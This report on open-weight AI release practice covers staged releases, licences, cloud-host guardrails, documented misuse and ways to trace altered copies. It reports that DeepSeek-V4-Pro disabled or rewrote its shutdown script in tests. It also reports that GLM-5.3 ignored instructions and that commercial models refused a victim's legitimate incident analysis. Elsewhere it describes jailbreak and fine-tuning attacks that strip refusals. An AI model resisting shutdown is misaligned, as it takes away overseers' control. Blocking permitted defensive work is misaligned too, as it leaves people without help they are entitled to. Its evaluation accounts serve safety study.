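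Outside evidence gives little reason to think that the hardening survives in a downloaded copy. Researchers at Anthropic, a competitor, got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques in most of their tests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that its predecessor, GLM-5.2, refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks set by SaferAI, a non-profit. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 might resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models, but added that people who host such a model themselves can circumvent its safeguards even if it resists jailbreaks well.

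Z.ai could answer all this fairly easily by publishing refusal and jailbreak results for the model as it stood on August 14 and for the one it released, both before and after a standard fine-tuning attack. The comparison would show whether the August training made refusals more resistant to fine-tuning.

Cornelißen argues that the download helps attackers less than the headlines suggest. Even the most heavily compressed version takes up 217 gigabytes, and someone who can afford the hardware to run it could also have paid $20 for access to a hosted model. The cost comparison is right, but the provider of a hosted model may notice the attack. Cornelißen also notes that in the week the weights came out, a hosted commercial model refused to help an open-source programmer analyse a flaw in their own software. A self-hosted model has no provider to block such work.

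### Did the weights arrive when promised?

Moonshot repeated the pattern with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model from whose post-training it had removed security material. It opened hosted access on October 23 and promised the weights by November 4. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed early on November 5 that the weights were on Hugging Face, so they were at most a day late.

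| Model | Hosted launch | Weights promised | Weights published | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | July 16 | By July 27 | July 27 | 11 days |
| GLM-5.3 | August 14 | In about two weeks | August 28 | 14 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 23 | By November 4 | By November 5 | 13 days at most |

The date for GLM-5.3 is in dispute. Cornelißen gives August 28, and noze gives August 25, three days ahead of the deadline. Z.ai may have uploaded the files on the 25th and opened them to the public on the 28th. If noze is right, the gap was 11 days, the same as for K3.

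### What a developer can learn in two weeks

Two weeks is enough for some useful work. Testers can run standard benchmarks, as the two institutes did with K3 in one week. They can also try jailbreaks, which took FAR.AI 15 minutes to two and a half hours per attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The developer can check its logs for the most common kinds of misuse and fix faults that affect many users.

A thorough outside evaluation takes longer. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, and CAISI completed its full assessment 22 days later, on July 8. AISI's results for K3.1 Pro came out in December, a month after the weights. A developer that wanted to act on such a report would also need time to retrain and retest the model.

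Seeing no serious misuse for two weeks is also weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose serious misuse of a hosted model happens at random times, once every 60 days on average, and the provider notices every case. The chance of seeing none in *t* days is then e^(−*t*/60).

| Length of hosted stage | Chance of seeing no serious misuse |
|---|---|
| 11 days | 83% |
| 14 days | 79% |
| 60 days | 37% |
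| 180 days | 5% |

So the developer would probably see no incidents in two weeks, even at a rate of six a year. In practice, it would also miss some incidents, and some attackers would wait until they could download the model, so a period with no detected incidents would be even less informative.

Two weeks is far too little time to fix vulnerabilities. Anthropic (2026) states on its disclosure dashboard that by November 2 it had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects. It knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Some reports were probably recent, and maintainers may have fixed flaws without telling Anthropic, but the backlog will plainly take months to clear because finding flaws is now much quicker than fixing them.

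That is a particular problem for GLM-5.3, because Z.ai's ledger still had more than 2,300 flaws under embargo on August 18, and ten days later anyone could download the model that had helped find such flaws. Someone who used it on the same projects could plausibly rediscover some of the embargoed flaws before the maintainers had a fix. Z.ai also launched an "Open Source Shield" programme to audit selected open-source projects and give developers access for defensive work. The programme is a sensible use of the head start, but two weeks isn't enough to clear a backlog of that size.

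Waiting longer also has a drawback, because open-weight models improve fast. Thinking Machines warns that the stages must move quickly enough for defenders' lessons to stay relevant. On ExploitBench, the best published open-weight score rose from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 to 32.2% for K3 and 54.4% for GLM-5.3 between mid-June and the end of August. A developer that waits six months may be protecting people from a model that others have already overtaken. It could reasonably wait until the most serious flaws its own model has found are addressed, without waiting for every possible lesson.

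### Safety, capacity or sales?

Releasing a model as a hosted service before offering it for download may serve several purposes unrelated to safety. For a while, the developer is the only company that can sell the model. The companies that will host it have time to get their software working, and both GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro soon had support for Huawei's chips. The wait also attracts attention. Before the K3 release, Moonshot's *Kimi K3* page on Hugging Face showed a countdown clock, the number of people waiting and an email sign-up.

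A shortage of computing capacity is a poor explanation for K3's delay, and preparation and publicity fit the evidence better. Krywko reports that demand had overwhelmed Moonshot's computers three days after the launch, but this was a reason to release the weights sooner, because other companies could then have served some of the customers. Moonshot had also planned the release date before it ran short of capacity.

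Safety doesn't explain the October gap well either. Moonshot already had exploit scores for the filtered K3.1 Pro when it announced the model, so it had done its main safety work by then. It may have run more tests in the following days, but its public case for releasing the weights didn't depend on them.

Z.ai has the best claim to have delayed a download for safety, because it gave that reason publicly, restricted the riskiest functions and brought in security partners. It was also selling subscriptions throughout the delay, though that doesn't make the reason false. The claim is weaker because the delay for GLM-5.3 was at most three days longer than the one Moonshot had set for K3 without any comparable warning about hacking. Chinese developers may simply take two weeks now to turn a hosted launch into a download, with or without a safety concern.

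A developer can make its motive easier to judge by announcing conditions for release along with the date. Z.ai could have said in August that it would withhold the weights if partners could restore compliance with malicious requests in a day of fine-tuning, or until maintainers had patched the critical flaws listed in its ledger. Outsiders could then have taken a missed deadline as evidence that the tests mattered and concluded from an on-time release that the model had passed them.

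## Licences, usage policies and third-party cloud hosts

A developer can attach legal terms to the weights it publishes, even though it can't watch what people do with them. A licence lets people copy, run and alter the model under certain conditions, and a usage policy lists purposes the developer forbids. Companies that host the model write their own contracts with customers and can check whether customers comply.

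### Whom a licence can bind

To enforce a licence, a developer has to learn of a breach, identify the person or company responsible and persuade a court to act. Companies such as banks and cloud providers mostly comply without being sued, because they are easy to identify, have money to lose and usually have their lawyers read the licence before their engineers install the model.

Anonymous downloaders face little risk of having a licence or usage policy enforced against them. Hugging Face lets developers require users to log in and accept terms before downloading a model, as Meta did with Llama, but the repository record for *GLM-5.3* shows that Z.ai left this setting off. The record also shows 442,064 downloads, and Z.ai has no list of who made them. Even a list would miss anyone who got the model from somebody else, and the model card for *GLM-5.3* links to 37 compressed versions and three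 fine-tuned ones.

Lawyers also disagree about whether copyright protects weights, since an algorithm produces them. If it doesn't, the developer has to rely on contract law, and someone who received a copy secondhand may never have agreed to a contract.

A licence's ban on harmful use adds little deterrence, even where it is enforceable. Someone who breaks into a hospital's network already risks prison, so the chance of a lawsuit from the model's developer is unlikely to stop them. Hacking is illegal whether or not the licence bans it. Bans are more useful to the many companies that want to follow the rules and need to know what they are.

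### The terms of current models

Meta and Google used to publish their open-weight models with lists of prohibited uses. Meta's terms for Llama, for example, forbade developing weapons and writing malware. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that both companies have since switched to Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that doesn't restrict what the software is used for. The old terms still apply to the older models.

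Many Chinese developers use the MIT licence, which is shorter and equally permissive. Moonshot's version for Kimi K2, reproduced in AboutCode's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*, allows anyone to deal in the software "without restriction" and to sell copies. Brand and Lambert trace the popularity of such licences in China to DeepSeek, which replaced its custom licence with MIT when it released R1. In 2026, however, licences have become more restrictive among the Chinese developers closest to the frontier and less restrictive among Western ones.

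| Model | Licence | Conditions beyond keeping the legal notices |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | MIT | None |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | MIT | None |
| Newer open models from Meta and Google | Apache 2.0 | None on purpose or revenue |
| Older Llama models | Meta's own | A list of prohibited uses; a separate licence for companies with more than 700 million monthly users |
| Older Gemma models | Google's own | A list of prohibited uses |
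| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax's own | Prohibited uses; an agreement with MiniMax above a revenue threshold |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot's own | An agreement with Moonshot for hosts with more than $20 million in annual revenue; large products must display the model's name |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai's own, close to MIT | A security review for hosts with more than $10 billion in annual revenue |

Some highly capable models have the most permissive terms in the table. Anyone may host DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, for example, without asking DeepSeek. According to Z.ai's model card, it scored 83.3% on CyberGym, the test of finding software flaws, about a point below GLM-5.3.

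### Kimi K3: hosts need Moonshot's agreement

Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 added one condition to the MIT text. A company had to display "Kimi K2" prominently in any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that K3's licence has the same condition for the name "Kimi K3", and also requires companies that sell "Model as a Service" to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot if they have more than $20 million in annual revenue.

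The definition of Model as a Service excludes customer-facing chatbots and features embedded in other products, so a supermarket could build K3 into its shopping app without an agreement. Companies outside the hosting business can also use the model internally without restriction.

The Interconnected blog calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Moonshot may have intended this. It had just run short of computing capacity, and its licence let other companies serve the excess demand while requiring the larger ones to reach an agreement with it first. Despite this condition, Willison found seven providers already offering K3 when the weights came out, through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to different hosts. Most of them charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million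 output tokens.

Moonshot could also use these agreements to require hosts to filter requests, keep logs and close the accounts of people who use K3 for attacks. It could end the agreement if a host didn't comply. It has much less leverage over a small host below the threshold.

### GLM-5.3: a security review for the largest hosts

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and earlier models under the MIT licence. It wrote a short licence in English and Chinese for GLM-5.3, whose weights it had held back for about two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. noze read the licence and reports in *GLM-5.3* that it follows the MIT text almost word for word and explicitly allows fine-tuning.

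The one added condition applies to a company if two things are true:

- The company or one of its affiliates runs a Model as a Service business. According to noze, this means giving other people access to inference (running the model) or fine-tuning, with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data.
- The company and its affiliates together have more than $10 billion in revenue over any 12 consecutive months.

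Such a company must pass a security review by Z.ai before using the model, or anything derived from it, for any commercial purpose.

Accounts of the licence differ on whether the $10 billion threshold applies to all of a host's revenue or only to its revenue from hosting models. The clause, which Brand and Lambert quote in full, refers to the "aggregate revenue" of the company and its affiliates and does not limit this to hosting. Under that wording, a retailer with $50 billion in sales would need the review even if its model-hosting subsidiary earned almost nothing.

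Because the review condition covers any commercial purpose, not just hosting, a large cloud provider would seem to need Z.ai's approval even for its own programmers to use GLM-5.3 at work, while a car maker of the same size that hosts no models would not.

The meaning of "affiliates" is the least certain part. The English text doesn't define it, but Brand and Lambert point out that the Chinese text uses 关联方, a term defined in Chinese law. If a large technology company owns a quarter of a small AI host, the host's lawyers can't easily tell whether the large company's revenue counts.

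noze lists two exclusions. One is for products that embed the model in particular features, as in the K3 licence. The other is for companies that merely relay requests to models hosted by others, as OpenRouter does.

The following examples assume that none of the companies has affiliates, and that only the first two sell access to models.

| Company | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider with $200 billion in annual revenue | Security review | Agreement with Moonshot |
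| Specialist host with $50 million | No extra condition | Agreement with Moonshot |
| Bank with $30 billion that uses the model internally | No extra condition | No extra condition |
| Shopping app with 150 million monthly users and a chatbot built on the model | No extra condition | Must display "Kimi K3" |

The clause leaves the review's scope and method to be "reasonably determined by Z.AI". It doesn't list what the company will inspect, set a deadline or include a right of appeal. A rejected host could argue in court that Z.ai's determination was unreasonable, but a host can't tell in advance what it has to do to pass.

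### Is the review about security?

There is a fair case that it is. Z.ai introduced the condition with the first model whose hacking ability it considered a reason for delay, and it released the weaker GLM-5.3-Flash under the plain MIT licence. The biggest clouds also have the most customers, so faults in their safeguards could affect the most people.

But a host's revenue is a poor measure of how careful it is. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are all far above the threshold, and all have security teams and rules against using their services for attacks. A small host that runs no filters and accepts anonymous payment needs no review, though an attacker would probably prefer it.

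Z.ai also sells access to GLM-5.3, so the clause gives it a say over whether its largest potential competitors may sell the same model. Brand and Lambert write that there are "obvious reasons" for such licences, but warn that the uncertainty discourages people from adopting the models. The US government put Z.ai, then called Zhipu, on a trade blacklist in January 2025, so American cloud providers would also have to consider what technical information they could lawfully give the company in a review.

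If the large clouds decide not to offer GLM-5.3, customers who want it will go to smaller hosts or run it themselves, and Z.ai will have moved some use of the model to places with less monitoring. noze is less concerned. It says the licence works like the MIT licence for a European company of ordinary size, though the condition keeps GLM-5.3 outside the standard definition of open source.

Z.ai could make the review more useful by publishing what it checks. A sensible list would include whether the host screens requests for attacks by default, whether customers can turn the screening off, how the host detects repeated misuse, and what it does with customers' fine-tuned copies. The company could apply the same list to every host that serves more than a certain number of people, whatever its revenue, and have an independent assessor check them.

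### What hosts add of their own

A cloud host has a far better chance than the developer of enforcing usage rules, because it bills the customer, processes the prompts and can close the account the day it finds a violation, without going to court.

A cloud host can set stricter terms than the developer did. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* page offers the model as a trial service under NVIDIA's own trial terms and its Open Model Agreement, and mentions the MIT licence only as additional information. A customer who breaks NVIDIA's rules can lose access to the trial, but can still download the same weights from DeepSeek under a licence with none of those rules.

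A developer's terms can also reach customers through the host. Databricks, a data and AI company, has a separate page of terms for Moonshot AI's Kimi models. Customers may not use the models or their output to build or improve anything that competes with Kimi, and they may not remove Moonshot's legal notices. Both rules protect Moonshot's business, but a developer could pass on a ban on cyberattacks in the same way. Without such an arrangement, the terms of the developer's own service don't apply to people who use the model elsewhere. Moonshot's *Kimi Terms of Services* (2026) cover the websites, apps and browser extensions that the company provides Kimi through, and someone who runs K3 at home uses none of these.

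Cloud hosts' filters vary more than their contracts, and depend largely on whether the host runs the model as a service or only rents out a machine. In 2025, Microsoft's AI platform, now called Foundry, applied a default filter to the open-weight models it ran as a service. The filter covered hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, but not exploit writing, and customers could turn it off for many of these models. Models that customers deployed on dedicated machines through the same platform came with no filter. Amazon Bedrock checked automatically for abuse, but its adjustable filters, called Guardrails, worked only once a customer had set them up. Google's Model Armor and the guardrails in Cloudflare's AI Gateway were also optional.

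Letting customers decide whether to switch on a safety filter suits honest businesses. A hospital may need a model to discuss self-harm, and a security firm may need one to analyse malware, so a filter that nobody could adjust would drive both away. But a customer who wants to misuse the model can also leave the filter off, so the host has to rely on checks the customer doesn't control, such as abuse detection and proof of identity.

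Fine-tuning makes the host's work harder because even innocent-looking data can weaken a model's refusals. Screening the data therefore isn't enough, and the host has to test the finished model or keep filters around it that the customer can't remove. SiliconFlow, a specialist host, avoids the problem with *GLM-5.3* by not offering fine-tuning for it, although it sells ordinary access at $1.40 per million input tokens. Amazon, by contrast, has let customers import their own altered copies of some models into Bedrock since 2024. Someone could remove a model's refusals elsewhere and upload the result, leaving the host's monitoring as the main protection.

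A developer choosing hosts for a release should ask whether guardrails are turned on for each model and each way of deploying it, because a host that says it has guardrails may mean a product that it sells but few customers have turned on.

### What guardrails added to DeepSeek-V4-Pro

Few studies measure what such protections achieve on an open-weight model. The most useful is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which tested DeepSeek's August 13 release with and without added guardrails.

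DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the work. Concordia says that it agreed its fee in advance, that the fee didn't depend on the results, and that DeepSeek couldn't revise or veto them. Concordia's staff designed the tests and ran them through an API, which lets programmers send requests to a hosted model.

Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) counts 36 evaluations in the 84-page report: 16 of what the model could do, 13 of how it tended to behave and seven of how well it withstood attacks. The evaluations covered hacking, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia compared the results with those of GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol and the previous V4 Pro, from April.

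The best-known result, described in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026), comes from a test of whether the model would let itself be switched off. Concordia gave the model a task on a computer that also contained a script to shut the model down once the task was done. The model disabled the script in 40% of relevant runs without guardrails and 12% with them. In one run without guardrails, it rewrote the script to print "shutdown suppressed" and carried on working.

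The guardrails therefore appear to have prevented about 70% of the rewrites, a large effect for a protection outside the weights. Rewrites still occurred in 12% of runs, or about one in eight, which is too many for a company that wants to rely on being able to stop the model.

Both figures warrant caution. Faisal reports that in 80% of the unguarded runs, the model showed signs of knowing it was being tested. It may have treated the script as part of a puzzle, and might behave better or worse in real work. Concordia itself advises care with this result.

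Faisal also notes that the public summary doesn't give the number of runs, which affects how likely it is that chance explains the difference. If there were 25 in each condition, the model rewrote the script ten times without guardrails and three times with them. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about one time in 20. With 100 runs in each condition, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

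The jailbreak tests are closer to what a host faces. When Concordia's testers adapted their attacks to the model's responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the field. Guardrails raised the scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, most in biology. Even the smallest gain is worthwhile, and a host can add guardrails without retraining the model.

Concordia found that the model could help people find and exploit software flaws but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. On some biology tests it did better than human experts or other human baselines, and it may help with tasks such as troubleshooting failed laboratory procedures. In all five fields it was less capable than both the best closed models and the best open-weight ones. Concordia argues that a less capable model can still be riskier to deploy if its safeguards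 are easy to bypass.

The study has two main limits for anyone choosing a host. According to Faisal, the guardrails were DeepSeek's own, so the results show what a provider can achieve, but Amazon or a small specialist may not achieve the same. Choosing the developer as host doesn't guarantee protection either, since FAR.AI's jailbreaks of V4-Pro worked on DeepSeek's own service.

The other limit is that Concordia tested the model only through the API and didn't fine-tune it. A private copy with its refusals trained away would probably do worse on the misuse tests than the unguarded model did.

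### One request in three places

Suppose someone asks GLM-5.3 to write a working attack on a flaw in a hospital's appointment system.

On Z.ai's own service, a user must have an account and accept Z.ai's terms. A screening system checks each request before the model answers. If the request passes, the model may still refuse because of its training, and Z.ai also monitors the model's work. Users may also have to prove their identity to use the most sensitive hacking functions. If a user keeps making harmful requests, Z.ai can close the account and adjust its filters to catch similarly worded requests from other users.

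The request may face just as many obstacles through a third-party host, or almost none. The model has the same trained refusals unless the host lets the customer fine-tune it or upload an altered copy. Whether there is a filter, and what it blocks, depends on the host and often on the customer's settings. The host may notice a pattern of attacks and close the account, but Z.ai will usually not hear about it, and the person can open an account with another host.

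When someone runs an open-weight model on a private machine, the only safeguard is the model's trained refusals. The user can try jailbreaks for as long as they like or fine-tune the model to remove its refusals. GLM-5.3's licence doesn't require a user who sells nothing to pass a review.

| Safeguard | Z.ai's service | Third-party host | Private machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms | Z.ai's, with loss of the account for a breach | The host's, with loss of the account for a breach | The licence, which Z.ai can rarely enforce |
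| Screening of requests and answers | Yes | Depends on the host and often on the customer | Only if the user installs it |
| Trained refusals | Yes | Yes, unless the customer can use an altered copy | Until the user removes them |
| Identity check | For the most sensitive hacking functions | Depends on the host | No |
| Monitoring | By Z.ai | By the host, if it does any | No |

If the person rents a bare machine from a cloud company, the case falls somewhere between the last two columns. The company knows who is paying and probably forbids attacks in its terms, but it normally doesn't monitor what happens on the machine, so it would be more likely to hear about the attack from the hospital than to see the prompt.

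## Misuse after release, and what can still be done

The provider of a hosted model has the prompts and can publish an account of the case when someone misuses it. If an attacker runs a private copy instead, investigators may never learn which model it was unless they recover the malware, seize a computer or find a server left exposed. The public record therefore probably understates misuse of open-weight models compared with closed ones. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, from December 2025, noted that there were few concrete examples of people using DeepSeek's models to cause serious harm, apart from some reported cyberattacks.

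Among the known cases of misuse, open weights made the clearest difference in those involving sexual abuse imagery. In most hacking and fraud cases, a closed model would have worked as well.

### Cyberattacks

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, reported that someone had emailed malware to government offices from a hijacked account. It attributed the attack, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence. The malware, called LAMEHUG, sent plain descriptions of tasks to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba that Hugging Face was hosting. It then ran the commands the model returned, which recorded details of the computer and collected documents.

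In February 2026, Amazon reported that a Russian-speaking attacker had used commercial AI services to help break into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. An independent researcher who examined the attacker's exposed server identified two of the services as DeepSeek and Claude.

Criminals also sell access to models. WormGPT is a brand name for chatbots that don't refuse harmful requests, and in June 2025 the security company Cato Networks described two versions offered on Telegram. One ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. The other ran on xAI's closed model Grok, with added instructions to ignore its usual rules.

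The much-discussed ransomware PromptLock was a research prototype, not an attack. The security company ESET found and named it in August 2025, and announced it as the first ransomware powered by AI. Researchers at New York University then explained that they had built it. PromptLock used gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published three weeks before ESET's announcement, to write scripts that searched and encrypted a victim's files.

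| Case | Status | Open-weight model | Did open weights matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMEHUG | Confirmed attack | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Probably not. It used a hosted copy, for routine commands that a closed model would also have written |
| FortiGate break-ins | Confirmed attack | DeepSeek, alongside Claude | Probably not. The attacker seems to have used both as ordinary commercial services |
| WormGPT on Mixtral | Confirmed product on sale | Mixtral | Somewhat. Another seller managed with Grok, but xAI could close that seller's account |
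| PromptLock | Demonstration | gpt-oss-20b | Yes. An attacker who runs the model needs no account that a provider could close |

One of the most ambitious known attacks of 2025 used a closed model. Anthropic reported in November that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. It estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic noticed the attack because the requests went through its own computers, and it banned the accounts.

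Those hackers had a reason to risk detection, because open-weight models were then clearly worse at such work. That reason is weaker now. By June 2026, GLM-5.2 did as well on AISI's narrow hacking tasks as a Claude model released after that campaign. A similar group could run GLM-5.2 privately, and there might be no provider's report on its attacks.

### Fraud, abuse imagery and biology

Fraud is the hardest kind of misuse to trace to a model because the victim has only a message or a recording. In May 2025, the FBI warned that criminals were using AI-generated voices to impersonate senior American officials, but it did not name the software. The criminals wouldn't have needed open weights, because commercial products were also open to misuse. Two months earlier, Consumer Reports had found that four of the six commercial voice-cloning products it examined had no effective check that the speaker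 had agreed to the cloning.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, counted 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Its analysts said offenders appeared to be fine-tuning freely available video models on real abuse footage. Openness matters a great deal here because a company that sells fine-tuning would have the illegal images on its own machines and strong reason to call the police, while someone with the weights can do the training at home. Transformer gives the older example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model found after release to be capable of producing such material. Its publisher eventually withdrew it, but copies still circulate widely.

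A closed model can also cause great damage of this kind if its provider is careless. In January 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days on the social network X, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children. After a public outcry, xAI and X restricted the feature for everyone, which nobody can do with the models the IWF described.

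The best-documented evidence on biological misuse comes from tests. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that they had used openly available protein-design models to rewrite 72 dangerous proteins so that their genetic sequences looked unfamiliar. Software that DNA manufacturers use to screen orders missed many of the new versions. The researchers made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have worked. Real misuse of a privately run model might also go unnoticed for a long time.

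### Copies without refusals

People who want a model without refusals rarely have to modify one themselves, because others have already shared modified versions. *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, a 2025 survey by Bahrad Sokhansanj, analysed 8,608 public repositories of language models with deliberately weakened safeguards. Sokhansanj tested 20 of the altered models on unsafe requests. They complied with 80.0% on average, compared with 19.2% for unaltered models.

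These 8,608 repositories were a tiny share of the about two million models of all kinds that Hugging Face held at the time. Many held compressed versions of the same model, so there were fewer distinct models than repositories. More than half used a file format designed for home computers, which suggests that their makers intended them for individuals as well as laboratories.

Models from the top 5% of uploaders accounted for more than 60% of downloads. Download counts measure use only roughly, since one person may download the same files many times and another may share a single download with a thousand people. They also don't show whether a downloader is a criminal, a novelist whose murder scene the original model refused to write, or a researcher who studies refusals.

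In 2025, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted nearly 35,000 downloadable add-ons that adapt an image model to produce pictures of a particular real person. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times, and 96% of the add-ons depicted women. Making an add-on took as few as 20 photographs.

Altered copies of a model seem to appear soon after its release. Le Fil IA (2026), a French news site about AI, reports that versions of GLM-5.3 without its restrictions were already online a month after Z.ai published the weights. The site gives no numbers, and AI agents write its articles and publish them without human review, so this is weak evidence about GLM-5.3 in particular, though it is consistent with what happened with earlier models.

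### Anthropic's warning about GLM-5.3

In a warning Anthropic published on September 29, 2026, Fasano and colleagues argue that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 "significantly" increases what malicious hackers can do, because it can build complete attacks and its safeguards are lax. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past those safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

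Anthropic sells Claude to the same companies that might otherwise use GLM-5.3, and two months earlier it had declined to sign the industry letter supporting open weights. OpenAI, another competitor, had also raised the alarm. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that its president, Greg Brockman, had warned on August 17 that open-weight models with such skills would probably speed up the growth of threats.

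The claim about ability holds up well without Anthropic's word for it:

- Z.ai's own score on ExploitBench more than doubled between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.
- Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation on October 30. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that it too found more than twice the predecessor's ability to develop attack code.
- The security firm Irregular gave the model 13 simulated attacks with several stages. It completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), which was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, it repeatedly ignored instructions.

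Irregular has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is not fully independent, but Z.ai and the Japanese government have no obvious reason to support Anthropic's argument.

The comparison of safeguards deserves more caution, because Claude's results include the effect of the filters and monitors around it. The results don't show that its trained refusals would last any longer than an open-weight model's if Anthropic published the weights. In practice this helps Anthropic's case, because it hasn't published them and the filters and monitors still apply.

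Whether attackers have gained much is also a matter of judgement. The warning rests on tests, not on attacks traced to GLM-5.3, and the model failed every attempt at ten of the 13 simulated attacks. But price is no longer much of an obstacle. Le Fil IA reports that in Anthropic's tests the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built a reliable attack on the Chrome browser for $20.40 at Z.ai's own rates. At that price, ten failed attempts would cost about $200.

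Anthropic concedes that defenders can use the same abilities. The best example came two months earlier, from a company that Anthropic's models had apparently refused to help.

### How GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face

Supporters of open weights often cite the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, before it knew that the intruders were OpenAI's models. The intruders used a rigged dataset to run code on one of the company's servers, then collected passwords and moved through several internal systems over a weekend.

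A monitoring system that uses language models to sort security alerts detected the break-in. To work out what the intruders had done, the security team had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, full of real attack commands. The team first sent this material to frontier models through commercial services, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. With the model's help, the team reconstructed the timeline, listed the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys in hours, and it says such work would usually take days.

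Hugging Face did not name the models that blocked it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, from DeepLearning.AI, identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable, and Fortune (2026) also reports that they were Anthropic's. Under its general policy for Fable 5, Anthropic expects to block high-risk security work, such as developing exploits or moving from one compromised system to another, until it can limit access to "known good actors". It accepts that security professionals do this work every day and that only the context separates them from criminals. A log of a break-in contains this kind of material, and a filter can't identify the sender from the log.

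Some accounts overstate the Chinese model's role. The headline of Wei (2026), *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, credits GLM-5.2 with stopping the attack, but the article describes the model's role as analysis and support. Hugging Face says its staff used GLM-5.2's analysis to work out where to look, and ended the intrusion by closing the flaw, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing the stolen credentials.

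Still, GLM-5.2 did help, and it did so because it rarely refuses, which is what its critics complain about. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its hacking benchmark, while GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. A model that rarely refuses is more useful to attackers, but also to victims who have to read an attacker's commands.

Hugging Face's business is sharing open models, so it also has an interest in this story, but its claims were restrained. It wrote that the episode was no argument against safety measures on hosted models, and that defenders should have a capable model of their own ready before an attack. Using a local model also meant that the log, which contained stolen credentials, never left Hugging Face's machines. A closed provider could not easily match that advantage, even if it verified security teams in advance.

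### Removing, blocking and tracing copies

A developer can't withdraw published weights, but other people can still act against misuse, with varying reach.

A repository can take a model down, but users can upload it elsewhere. In May 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people after pressure from payment companies. Within two months, the news site 404 Media found that users had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Removal therefore works mostly against casual users, who take whatever comes up first in a search. It can still help when a few uploaders account for most downloads, because closing their accounts could sharply cut the supply for a while. Removal doesn't affect copies on private disks, and a ban on every model with weakened refusals would also remove copies that researchers and security teams use.

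The law can also discourage people from keeping a copy of a model. In February 2025, the British government announced a new offence of possessing, making or distributing an AI tool designed to produce child sexual abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. Such a law suits models that have only one plausible purpose, so it would be a poor fit for a general language model without refusals.

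Cloud hosts can do more than repositories because they can stop a model while someone is using it. LAMEHUG depended on a hosted copy of Qwen, so Hugging Face could disable the malware's AI component by revoking the access keys in the malware. Hosts could also warn each other about customers they ban, which would make it harder for those customers to move their operations to another host. Hosts' default filters vary widely. Hosts have no influence over models run on private machines, so they can do the most about models like Kimi K3, which few people can run at home, and the least about models that fit on a gaming computer.

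Hosts and repositories first have to recognise an altered model. The simplest method is to compare hashes, which are short codes computed from files, but changing one number in the weights produces a completely different hash. Comparing the weights themselves is more reliable, since a fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to the original's. If investigators can see only a model's answers, they can check whether it picks the same words as a known model more often than unrelated models do. In 2025, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena tried this on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters. Between 90 and 95% of the matches they reported were correct, and they found 80 to 90% of the derived models.

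Tracing of this kind identifies the parent model, not who altered it or who used it. A developer that gives weights to a few vetted researchers can make a different tiny change to each copy and find out later whose copy leaked. This can't be done with a public download because everyone gets the same file.

### Export controls

Export controls have little left to restrict once weights are on a public website. American export rules generally exclude information that anyone can obtain freely. The Biden administration's January 2025 rule on model weights exempted published weights, and the Trump administration dropped the whole rule that May. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

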